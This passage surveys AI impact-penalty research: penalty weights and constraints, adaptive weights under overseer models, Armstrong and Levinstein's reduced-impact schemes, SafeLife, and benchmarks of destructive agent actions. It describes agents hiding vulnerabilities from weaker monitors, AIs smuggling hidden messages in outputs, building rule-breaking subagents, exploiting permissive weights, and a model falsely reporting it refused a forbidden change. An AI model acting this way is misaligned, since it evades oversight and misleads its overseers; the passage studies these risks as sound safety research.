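Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where changing the penalty weight can't help. The penalty is based on the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't operating. Suppose one reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another, equally productive, releases a larger mass of oxygen. If the weight is low enough for the AI to run the plant, it prefers the toxic reaction.

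### The weight as the multiplier of a constraint

The weight partly serves to convert units. Measuring Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies every score by 1.44, so the designer must divide the weight by 1.44 to get the same behaviour. The weight can also reflect how much the designer distrusts the objective. In the formula for correlated proxies that Liu and colleagues build on, the weight rises as the proxy's correlation with the true reward falls, but a designer who can't measure the true reward can only guess that correlation.

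Lindner and colleagues also connect the weight to a limit on impact. Suppose the designer maximizes u while keeping R at or below ε. The Lagrange multiplier of this constraint is the rate at which the highest achievable u rises as ε increases.

Suppose the measure covers only the vase and the robot can choose between its plans at random. With a limit of 0.005, it can follow the careful plan on half of all days and stand idle on the rest. Raising the limit to 0.006 allows the careful plan on 60% of days, which adds 0.095 to the probability of delivery, so the multiplier is about 95. Above a limit of 0.01, the robot can gain only by replacing the careful plan with the hasty one, and the multiplier drops to 0.026. Suitable weights lie between these two multipliers.

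With total variation over all four outcomes, the multiplier is 0.999 for every limit up to 0.96, because the best policy always mixes idleness with the hasty plan. A limit of 0.955 still selects the careful plan if the robot must commit to one plan, since the hasty plan's impact is 0.96. But a robot that can choose at random does slightly better by following the hasty plan on 99.5% of days and standing idle on the others. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to each plan the robot might carry out instead of to the average.

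Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use explicit limits for any non-negotiable requirement. In their simplest example, a system must choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) at or below ε. For ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If the system instead minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x), it chooses x = π/2 for any weight c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any weight above 1, which leaves cos(x) at its maximum. Even setting c to the Lagrange multiplier at the right answer, 0.577, leads to x = π/2. In general, a fixed weight can reach only solutions on the outer edge of the trade-off between the two quantities, and the careful plan lies just inside that edge.

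They recommend a weight that changes during training, rising while the system exceeds the limit and falling while it is below it. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights achieved this, but an adjustable weight did at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds. A stated limit also makes a change of policy easier to see, because raising the limit openly relaxes the requirement, whereas a developer can describe lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning.

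### Lowering the weight step by step

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it could be dangerous to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might take a million steps during which the AI does nothing, then skip the whole safe range in a single step. On the robot's full table, even tiny steps would fail because there is no safe range.

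Fixed steps can also miss a wide range. Suppose the designer uses the measure that covers only the vase, starts at 1,000 and subtracts 100 each time. The robot stands idle at every weight down to 100, then takes the hasty plan when the weight reaches zero. Halving the weight works better here, because the fifth value, 62.5, leads to the careful plan. Repeated halving finds any range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end, as long as the search starts above it.

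How wide the range is depends on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a good plan. Let doing nothing score 0 on both the task and impact, let a good plan score g on the task, and let every catastrophic plan score at most 1 on the task but have at least k times the good plan's impact. The ratio between the two ends of the range is then at least

g(k − 1) / (1 − g)

For g = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 9, so halving can't skip the range. With total variation, k can't be that large when the task itself has a large effect. The careful plan scores 0.95, and no catastrophe can score more than 1, so k is at most 1.05.

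Each trial also involves running the AI. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to keep about half of its parameters. Finding the right penalty weight by bisection took seven training runs, including one at each end of the interval. At the low end, an impact penalty is too weak, so the search involves running an unsafe AI. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not in a test where the AI can affect the world.

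### Adjusting the weight while the system runs

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight after deployment. The designer specifies how often violations may happen, and the system searches for the weight. At each step it considers several actions, including a safe default a₀. A group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, gives each action a score qᵢ. The penalty adds up the differences from the default:

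Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λₜΔ(a), where U is the main agent's score. An overseer qᵢ can be any function that assigns numbers to actions. If each qᵢ is the forecast probability of one outcome, Δ is twice the total variation distance between the outcome distributions forecast for acting and for taking the default, so the method also works with a measure based on probabilities.

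After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels 19 safe steps, which corresponds to a violation rate of one in 20.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After T steps, the average loss equals α plus (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT). There is some threshold, λ*, above which the penalty outweighs any possible gain and the system always takes the default. The default has no loss, so the weight then falls, and it can never exceed λ* + η. This gives

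average loss ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. If λ* is 1 and the weight starts at zero, the bound is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. In the worst case for this example, the system commits 11 violations in a row before the weight is high enough to stop it.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The agent had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project. The default was the patch written with the least effort.

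| Setting | Chosen patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stay close to their targets, but keeping them there means the agent solves fewer issues. Without a penalty, it solves 17 percentage points more issues than the default, while with a 5% target it solves only 2.3 points more. In another test, the chance of a secret instruction rose from 20% to 80% partway through. With a 5% target, the violation rate after the increase was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a system in which the overseers voted and the passing mark adapted.

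The loss of reward varied more in two text-based adventure games. In one, a 15% target reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. In the other, a 10% target reduced it from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter.

One experiment compared an adjustable penalty weight with a fixed one in a grid world with seasons. Animals were common in summer and rare in winter, and the agent had to cross the grid without harming them. With the fixed weight, it once waited 33 steps in winter, when there were few animals to harm. When the violation rate was about 23% in both cases, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

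The method can become too permissive and use up its allowance of violations. Each safe step lowers the weight, so a long period of good behaviour makes the next violation easier. With the settings above, 200 safe steps lower the weight by 1. An AI could exploit this by waiting for the right moment, and the paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Setting α to zero stops the weight from falling, but the bound still allows up to 11 violations in the example.

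This method also depends on the observed loss. If inspectors miss half of all violations, the system keeps the observed rate at 5%, but the true rate is about 10%. If losses appear up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/T, which is small for a failed software test but large for harm that takes years to appear. If a harmful action leaves every overseer's score unchanged, Δ is zero and no penalty weight can prevent the action. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every action except the default has a positive penalty.

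An adjustable weight also can't make up for a poor measure. Suppose the robot uses total variation over all four outcomes and a target of a broken vase on 10% of days. The weight settles near the point where the robot switches between standing idle and the hasty plan. The robot meets the target by following the hasty plan on about 23% of days, and the box arrives on only 24% of days. The careful plan would deliver the box on 97% of days and leave the vase broken on 2%, but the robot never chooses it.

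### Leaving the AI's message out of the penalty

Even the news that an AI acted may count as a large impact, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt the intended effect from the penalty.

Their simplest method exempts the AI's output. The AI is in a sealed box and sends out a message O. If the AI fails to start, a backup device sends a random message instead, so every message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then compares the two futures given the same message:

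R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not-X, O)|

where V is a cell of the coarse-grained world. Suppose the message is a design for a battery. People build the battery in both cases, so its effects cancel. If the AI also copies itself onto outside computers, the copies exist only on the X side, and the AI is penalised for them.

The message can still be arbitrarily dangerous. If it contained the code of a second AI and a persuasive reason to run it, people might run that code in both cases, and the comparison would show no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this. Their method blocks the other ways an AI could affect the world, so the operators have only the message to worry about.

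The comparison also depends on an extremely unlikely event. A random device with 30 symbols produces a given 100-character message with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, so an AI that treats the message as evidence will infer that something else wrote it, such as another AI. If its baseline consists mostly of worlds where another AI has escaped, its own escape might look normal. The designers can avoid this by intervening on the device instead of conditioning on the message.

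### Conditioning on success

A second method puts something else in the box that can write a sensible message, such as a person, a chatbot or a less capable AI. A sensible message then no longer shows that the AI is running. On its own, this change would only encourage the AI to imitate the chatbot perfectly, so the designers base the comparison on whether the advice works.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the operators want to get rich. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the AI's advice was good (event A). The penalty compares P(·|X, A) with P(·|not-X, A), so a world where the AI's advice made them rich has to resemble one where advice from the other source happened to do the same. The AI can make success much more likely, but it can't do so in an unusual way.

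The same change gives the robot a range of suitable weights. Let A be the delivery of the box. The vase is broken on 4.8% of days with a delivery in the baseline, 1.0% under the careful plan and 39.8% under the hasty one. The total variation distances from the baseline are now 0.037 for the careful plan and 0.35 for the hasty one, and the careful plan is best for any weight between about 0.03 and 25. The designer has specified what the robot should achieve without listing the vase as something to protect.

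Armstrong and Levinstein use an announcement because it is easier to define than wealth. Telling an AI to make the announcement happen would be dangerous, since the AI could threaten the operators or forge their statement. Here the announcement only picks out successful cases in a world without the AI, where nothing that powerful is trying to fake it.

Success must not be too unlikely without the AI. In a more exact version of the example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, the backup picks one at random, and A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. P(A|not-X) is then 1/1000. If the two futures match exactly given A, then for any outcome h that accompanies success,

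P(h and A | X) ≤ P(h | not-X) / P(A | not-X)

So the AI can make such an outcome at most 1,000 times as likely as it was, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/1000. It could raise the probability of a disaster from a baseline of one in a million to one in a thousand.

For harder tasks, the limit becomes weak and the baseline can become misleading. Suppose the backup would find a working cancer drug once in a million attempts, but the operators would announce a success by mistake once in 10,000. Given the announcement, 99% of the baseline consists of mistakes, so the AI is compared mostly with worlds where the drug doesn't work. In the stocks example, mistakes at a rate of one in 100,000 would make up only 1% of the baseline.

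The comparison also leaves out every case where the AI fails. A robot that delivered the box on 97% of days and burned down the building on the other 3% would receive no penalty for the fires, because those days don't satisfy A. The designers would need another penalty that compares unsuccessful days with days when the backup also failed.

### Splitting the task between two AIs

The asteroid example doesn't exempt any output from the penalty. One AI gives the first coordinate for the laser, another gives the second, and each acts as if the other's answer will be scrambled. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this effective disbelief. The AI gets a constant reward if some event Z happens, so it acts as if Z were impossible.

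Let Z be the event that the second coordinate arrives intact, which has probability 0.99. Suppose the first AI earns a reward of 1 for a correct coordinate, and μ is 2. An ordinary low-impact AI would refuse to answer, because a correct coordinate lowers the probability of a collision from 1 to about 0.01, which makes the penalty 1.98. With effective disbelief, the AI calculates both the reward and the penalty as if the second coordinate were scrambled. If a scrambled coordinate is one of 10,000 random positions, the laser hits the asteroid with probability 0.0001, and the penalty is only 0.0002. The AI therefore gives the correct coordinate, and so does the other AI.

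One reader of *High impact from low impact* objected that the AI must assign some probability to the right second coordinate arriving another way. The calculation shows that a small probability does no harm. But if the operators could fire the laser at all 10,000 positions, the first coordinate would be enough to save the Earth, and the first AI would again refuse to give it.

Another reader asked why the task needs two AIs if designers can make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong answered that a false assumption and a low impact are each easier to define than deflecting an asteroid without undue impact. This explains why designers would use a false assumption, but not why they would need a second AI. A single AI that acted as if the laser would misfire could apparently give both coordinates.

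Splitting is more useful when one AI's answer would have a large effect as soon as people read it. Even a yes-or-no question can be split between two AIs. The designers choose an unrelated question whose answer people consider equally likely to be yes or no. One AI answers the unrelated question, and the other says whether the two questions have the same answer. Neither reply alone tells people anything about the original question, but together they reveal its answer.

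In every version, each AI is penalised only for the effects it would have without the other, so the penalty exempts harmful effects that need both AIs as well as the intended one. *High impact from low impact continued* describes how an AI can exploit this by building a robot that behaves well only when the other AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to prevent this, and to let the AIs move about and see each other, by having each AI learn general rules such as "don't take over the world" on the assumption that the other is off. Each would then build a subagent that followed those rules in all circumstances.

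The rules have to carry over correctly to the case where both AIs are on. A subagent might conclude that low impact forbids giving the correct coordinate, though the designers could prevent this by conditioning on a successful deflection. Worse, an AI might learn a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule fits every case the AI considered while learning. It looks artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such rules. They compare this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "green" and "grue", so the observations alone don't show which word will fit later ones.

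Vanessa Kosoy questioned the asteroid example in a comment under Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). She argued that if the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe system that only solves mathematical problems and ask it for the coordinates. If they need the AI to work out the physics, even a correct coordinate could affect the world in a way they didn't foresee. If the laser needs six digits and the AI supplies 20, for example, the other 14 could carry a hidden message of about 46 bits. The designers could remove that message by rounding the number, but only if they had thought of the possibility.

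## Testing a measure in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can run the same world with and without the agent and look for side effects nobody anticipated. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test of this kind, which scores an agent by comparing two distributions of states. The agents had no access to the score during training.

### The SafeLife board

SafeLife takes its physics from Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns of live squares never change. Others repeat, move across the grid or grow chaotically.

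The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove dots next to it. In the creation task, it earns 3 points for each dot it places in a blue goal square. In the removal task, it earns 1 point for each red dot it removes. When it has done enough, it can leave through an exit for one more point.

Green patterns have no effect on the score, but they are often fragile and close to the goals. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep creating dots at random, maintaining a yellow pattern that never settles. A yellow pattern soon grows back after a disturbance, but a green one generally doesn't. The levels test whether an agent can learn to leave the green patterns alone when its reward doesn't depend on them.

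### Comparing two runs of the board

The side-effect score takes five steps:

1. Run the level with the agent until it finishes, at time t.
2. Let the board continue for 1,000 more steps without the agent, and record every state.
3. Go back to the start, run t steps in which the agent does nothing, and record the next 1,000 states in the same way.
4. For each square and each type of cell, calculate the share of the 1,000 states in which that type of cell occupies the square. This share is the density.
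5. Calculate the earth mover's distance between the two maps of densities, separately for each type of cell.

The baseline is therefore inaction since the start, in the form of a distribution instead of a single state. For two squares that are m moves apart, counting only horizontal and vertical moves, the distance is

d = tanh(m/5)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so d is 0.20 for neighbouring squares and 0.96 for squares ten moves apart. If one map has more total density than the other, each unmatched unit counts as 1. Creating a dot therefore counts about as much as bringing one from far away.

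A board with seven green dots is small enough to work out by hand. Four of the dots form a two-by-two block, which never changes because each dot has three live neighbours. The other three form a row called a blinker, which switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. Without the agent, the block's four squares and the blinker's centre each have a density of 1, and the four squares that share an edge with the centre each have a density of 0.5.

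| Effect of the agent | Earth mover's distance | Divided by seven dots |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the blinker in place, one step out of phase | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilds the block one square to the right | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Removes one end of the blinker | 3 | 0.43 |
| Rebuilds the block ten squares to the right | 3.85 | 0.55 |
| Removes the whole block | 4 | 0.57 |

The out-of-phase blinker scores zero because its densities over 1,000 steps are the same. If the test compared single states, one blinker would be horizontal and the other vertical, and the distance would be 0.76. Removing one end of the blinker scores 3 rather than 1 because the two remaining dots have one neighbour each and die. When the block moves one square, two of its four squares overlap with the old position. The other two dots each move two squares, adding 0.38 each to the distance.

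Averaging each square separately discards information about how squares vary together. Suppose two green blocks each survive in half of all futures. They might always survive together, or exactly one might survive in each future. The densities are 0.5 in both cases, so an agent that changed one situation into the other would score zero.

### Samples over time and the noise floor

The 1,000 states come from one run with the agent and one without it. Wainwright and Eckersley use states at many times in one future to stand in for states at one time in many futures. This works if the board is approximately ergodic, meaning that each possible state occurs about as often in one long run as it does across many runs. They argue that this holds in SafeLife because patterns either settle down or keep regrowing on time scales much shorter than 1,000 steps. The small board also limits rare structures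 that could grow without end.

The assumption fails when chance can cause a permanent change. Suppose a random pattern has a 50% chance of spreading to the block and destroying it for good, whatever the agent does. Across many futures, the block's squares have a density of 0.5 with or without the agent, so the true distance is zero. But in a single pair of independent runs, there is a 50% chance that the block survives in only one of them. An agent that did nothing would score 4 in those cases and 2 on average. Armstrong meant his rule of estimating before subtracting to prevent this error. SafeLife's test levels reduce the risk by fencing in the spawners. In a less orderly environment, the tester would need many separate runs with the agent and many without it.

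Even when the assumption holds, 1,000 states give only an estimate. If nothing on the board is random, two runs without the agent match exactly and the distance is zero. With spawners, two such runs differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This is the noise floor, the score when the agent has changed nothing. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded states, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 4,000 states, and reaching 0.01 takes about 100,000. A yellow score of 0.09 in SafeLife is therefore no evidence of a side effect, and a real effect much smaller than 0.1 would be hard to detect.

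### First results

Wainwright and Eckersley trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning and tested them on boards of 26 by 26 squares. The agents played 100 fixed levels of each type, 10 times per level. An agent had to complete at least half of its task before the exit would open, so it could skip parts it couldn't do safely.

During training, some agents also lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting state and got the points back if the cell returned to that state. This simple penalty ignored the goal squares and the agent's own position. The table shows the results for several values of λ, as fractions of the maximum for each level.

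| Task | λ | Task completed | Side effects, green | Side effects, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Removal, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Creation, with spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
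| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Removal, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On static boards, a weight of 1 reduced damage to green patterns by 30% to 40% and lowered the agents' task completion by about 6 percentage points. Higher weights reduced the damage further, mostly because the agents did less.

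On boards with spawners, the penalty worked much worse. In the removal task, a weight of λ = 0.5 raised the yellow score from the noise floor to 0.91, meaning the agent wiped out nearly all the random patterns. This happened because the starting-state baseline counts every new dot from a spawner as a change. Suppose a spawner keeps 20 dots alive on squares that began empty. At this weight, the penalty for those dots is 10 points, so clearing them is worth as much as removing ten red dots. According to Wainwright and Eckersley, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns. The penalty also raised the average number of steps per level from 131 to 988.

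They conclude that the penalty makes agents less safe around random patterns. Their figures support this strongly for the removal task, but in the creation task the yellow score rose only at the highest penalty weight, when the agent had almost stopped doing the task. In the removal task, the agent with the highest penalty weight has the best green score in the table, 0.01, but it completed only 1% of its task. Side-effect scores are therefore hard to interpret without task scores.

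In a third type of level, the agent only had to reach the exit through a mixture of fragile and random patterns. Without a penalty, it succeeded 64% of the time. A penalty weight of just 0.1 lowered the success rate to 6.7%, while damage to green patterns stayed about the same, at 0.65 compared with 0.62.

These are early results with simple agents. Scores varied widely between levels. In the static removal task, for example, green damage had a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Each row for the static tasks describes a single trained agent, so repeating the training might give different numbers.

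### Keeping the test measure out of training

Wainwright and Eckersley insist that developers use the score only for testing. An agent trained to lower it would learn to satisfy this particular test, and a good result would no longer show that the agent avoids side effects in general. Calculating the score also requires a perfect simulation of the board's future, which an agent in the real world wouldn't have. They also rule out penalties that treat the colours differently, such as one that protects green cells and ignores yellow ones, because the agent has to find out for itself which patterns are hard to restore.

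A related signal can still be useful in training. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents in SafeLife. The first, the safe agent, had no task and learned only from a side-effect signal that SafeLife provides at every step. The second learned the task while minimising

task loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities

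This makes the safe agent a base policy for the task agent. One of the distances was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint and is at most ln 2.

Miret and colleagues used the comparison of 1,000 later states to score the agents on 100 levels not used in training. The agents' side effects were about as low as those of agents that had the penalty subtracted directly from their reward. A safe agent trained on one task also worked on others without further training. For example, one trained on static removal levels could guide an agent creating patterns on boards with random changes. In removal with random patterns, the agent with the penalty subtracted from its reward caused very few side effects but failed at the task, while the new method's agents learned it.

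Training and testing were not fully separate, though. Miret and colleagues checked each agent on the test levels every 100,000 steps and reported the version that finished fastest, so they partly selected the agents by their performance on the test levels. In the same year, Turner and two co-authors adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife.

For current coding agents, the training signal can closely resemble the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model if it didn't revert them. It then built an evaluation of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. A good result shows that the training worked on the behaviour it targeted, but is weaker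 evidence about kinds of damage the training didn't cover.

The starting state also can't be the baseline when a user is editing the workspace, because it would reward the agent for undoing the user's edits. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained agents to undo their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated user work. The baseline in that case is the workspace as it would be with the user's changes but without the agent's.

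In a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI inserted user changes into the workspace to see whether the model would overwrite them. The model scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. When the score also required a correct solution, both models got 0.44. The combined score is more informative because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect avoidance score. OpenAI reports that in realistic computer environments, the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

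### Before-and-after tests of office and coding agents

Most other tests of this kind run in a sandbox where only the agent makes changes, so the tester can compare the final database or workspace with a fresh copy. But the task itself requires some changes, and the tester has to separate these from the side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* does this with its list of permitted changes. The software extracts every successful change from the record of a run and subtracts the permitted ones:

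unauthorised changes = changes made − changes permitted

An unauthorised change counts even if the agent later reverses it, whereas a comparison of final states would miss a reversed change. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, and in half of those someone outside the organisation could see the effect. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Runs were about twice as likely to include an unauthorised change when the records depended on one another or were spread over several programs.

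Another possible baseline is the state that a correct solution would produce. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the final database with one produced by replaying a correct solution. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo and Zhuravel, 2026) likewise defines success as the expected change in the environment, for 224 tasks on replicas of business software. With this baseline, the intended effect doesn't count as impact. However, an unfinished task and an unrequested change both count as mismatches, so a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show which occurred.

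*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) judges coding agents on their commands as well as on changes to a freshly prepared workspace. Of the 13 models tested on 716 tasks, even the best had a harmful-violation rate above 54%. This rate isn't comparable with the 15.2% for office tasks, because some of the workspaces contain planted malicious instructions, others contain warnings that the agent has to notice, and merely recommending an unsafe action can count as a violation.

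### Repeating the run and checking the instrument

For all these comparisons, we need to know what changes when the agent does nothing harmful. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, replayed the same actions on freshly created databases and found that only the timestamps differed. The comparison therefore ignores columns that vary this way, which leaves practically no noise floor. It then matches rows one by one and counts a run as damaging if it made an irreversible change outside the task, such as deleting another customer's record or bypassing a required approval.

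Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks, repeating each task at least eight times. No model did damage on every run of any task. On one task, which required an advisory board's approval before a change could go ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. The untouched database never contains this damage, so if the description records only whether damage occurred, the total variation distance from the baseline is the damage rate, 0.16. A single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, and a tester needs 18 runs to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%, since 0.84¹⁸ is about 0.05.

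A single run missed the damage 80% of the time for the models used in developing the test, averaged over 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes went wrong. For models that Khurdi had held back, the figure was 57.5%, from only five combinations. He had also designed the tasks to cause damage often but not always, so it is less surprising that no task always failed.

The comparison found damage that other methods missed. On the approval task, the original benchmark checked only a few columns of the database, so it passed all 21 damaging runs that left the change's status alone but altered something else, such as its description or implementation plan. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but declared that it had refused, so a reader of the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

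Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, checked the instrument more directly. Before the experiment, they deliberately damaged each of nine database systems and confirmed that their comparison detected the damage. The comparison later correctly detected that one database had lost all its contents during a read-only task, but the agent hadn't caused the loss. No command could have done so, and the most likely explanation is that the test software restarted the server.

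The experiment tracked only every fiftieth record, and transcripts later showed that agents had sometimes deleted records without touching a tracked one. The main score counted only losses that remained after an attempt to recover the data. Four small open-weight models caused losses in 14.4% of runs on the Cassandra database with its default settings. None of these losses was permanent, because Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table. On MySQL and SQLite, about 15% of runs ended in permanent loss. The recovery attempt came seconds after the mistake. A later attempt could fail on a system such as ClickHouse, where the command that restores a deleted table works for only eight minutes by default.

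Counting runs with permanent loss can overstate the damage. In 215 of the 392 such runs under default settings, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy, and the original records survived. Most of these 215 runs came from a task whose instructions were to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Khurdi's severity ratings can understate the damage, because they depend on the type of change and not on its size. In one run, the agent reassigned 189 support cases that had nothing to do with the task, and the rating was "low", the same as for reassigning a single case.

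## Whether a small change in probabilities means little harm

Even a reliable total variation score doesn't measure harm directly, but it does limit how much expected harm the AI can add. If the score is ε, the AI has raised the probability of any event in the description by at most ε. If the harm of outcomes ranges from zero to H, the AI adds at most ε × H to the expected harm. A score of 0.001 therefore limits the added expected loss to five cents when the worst outcome is a broken $50 vase, but it allows up to 1,000 additional expected deaths when the worst outcome is a million deaths.

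The bound doesn't cover harms that the description leaves out, and some serious harms change very little in the records. In one case in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks an assistant to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two emails with the same subject. If the assistant guesses, it adds only one message to the records, but that message may give an outsider the wrong information. The benchmark therefore checks whether the user authorised each change instead of measuring how much changed. On ambiguous requests like this one, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time. This rate measures noncompliance rather than harm, because it ignores how serious the consequences were.

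An agent can cause harm and still score exactly zero. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating a dish of sushi. Suppose an agent locks the door every day and throws the dish away on one day in ten. The dish still disappears with probability 0.10. If the description records only whether the dish is gone, the total variation is zero, even though the person never eats. Krakovna concluded that the comparison should use the specific future that would have happened, not an average over futures. A tester can do this in a simulator by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna had no satisfactory method for the real world. Her suggestion also conflicts with the remedy for chaos, which depends on averaging.

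### The same score for a rescue and an accident

High scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a vase on an unsteady shelf has a 0.40 probability of breaking if the robot does nothing, and the robot lowers this to 0.01 by moving the vase somewhere safe. The total variation is 0.39, the same as for the hasty plan, which raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.40. Kullback–Leibler divergence is lower for moving the vase, 0.46 nats against 1.18, but only because an intact vase was already fairly likely. None of these formulas measures which outcome is better.

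In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, a penalty on the mass of waste favours a little toxic waste over a lot of oxygen. Comparing probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the toxic reaction poisons a river with probability 0.02, while the oxygen reaction is certain to raise the reading on an air sensor slightly. If the description covers both the river and the sensor, the toxic reaction scores 0.02 and the harmless one scores 1.

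The penalty also discourages improvements that nobody asked for. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant's AI finds a way to capture carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The AI should do so, but an impact penalty would encourage it not to. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely.

Krakovna discussed Armstrong's example of a case in which even a detailed physical description may not be enough. A robot passing a swimming pool knocks a bucket of water into it. The loss matters only if the water is special to someone. Spills of ordinary and special water can look the same in every variable the designer recorded, so the measure needs some information about what people value. A designer could add a variable for special water, but only after learning that somebody cares about it.

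### Turner's objection to comparing states

Turner's 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues more generally that researchers had been measuring how different the world is, when they should have asked why an event seems like a big deal to someone. His answer is that the event changes the person's ability to get what they want, which he calls attainable utility. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change but would matter to no one. Losing your keys or failing an important exam can matter a great deal, even though it changes very little in the physical world.

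Turner grants that an event can have an impact only if something physically changes. So if a state description records whether a door is locked, locking somebody in produces a total variation of 1. If the description also records the door's colour, repainting the door produces a total variation of 1 as well. Comparing states can detect both changes, but it can't rank them by importance unless the designer supplies the ranking.

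One commenter replied that an AI compares states using its internal model rather than full physical descriptions. A useful AI's model would give little weight to air molecules and a lot to people, so distances within that model might be a good enough measure. However, the weights would reflect what the AI needs for its task. A factory AI could model steel prices in detail but its neighbours' health only crudely.

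Attainable utility has its own difficulty, because people can be wrong about what they can attain. If an AI preserves what they believe they can attain, it has a reason to deceive them. In Turner's example, a driver is about to go over a cliff and will realise it if she keeps thinking. Realising it would lower what she believes she can attain, so the AI would distract her. If the AI instead preserves what people can really attain, it has to interpret wishes about things that don't exist, such as a wish for happy ghosts. Turner agreed that the theory wasn't precise enough to serve as an AI's objective. He presented it as an account of human intuitions, and proposed a more practical measure based on the AI's own abilities.

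### Which states the agent can still reach

Krakovna and her co-authors had already proposed a measure based on the agent's abilities. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

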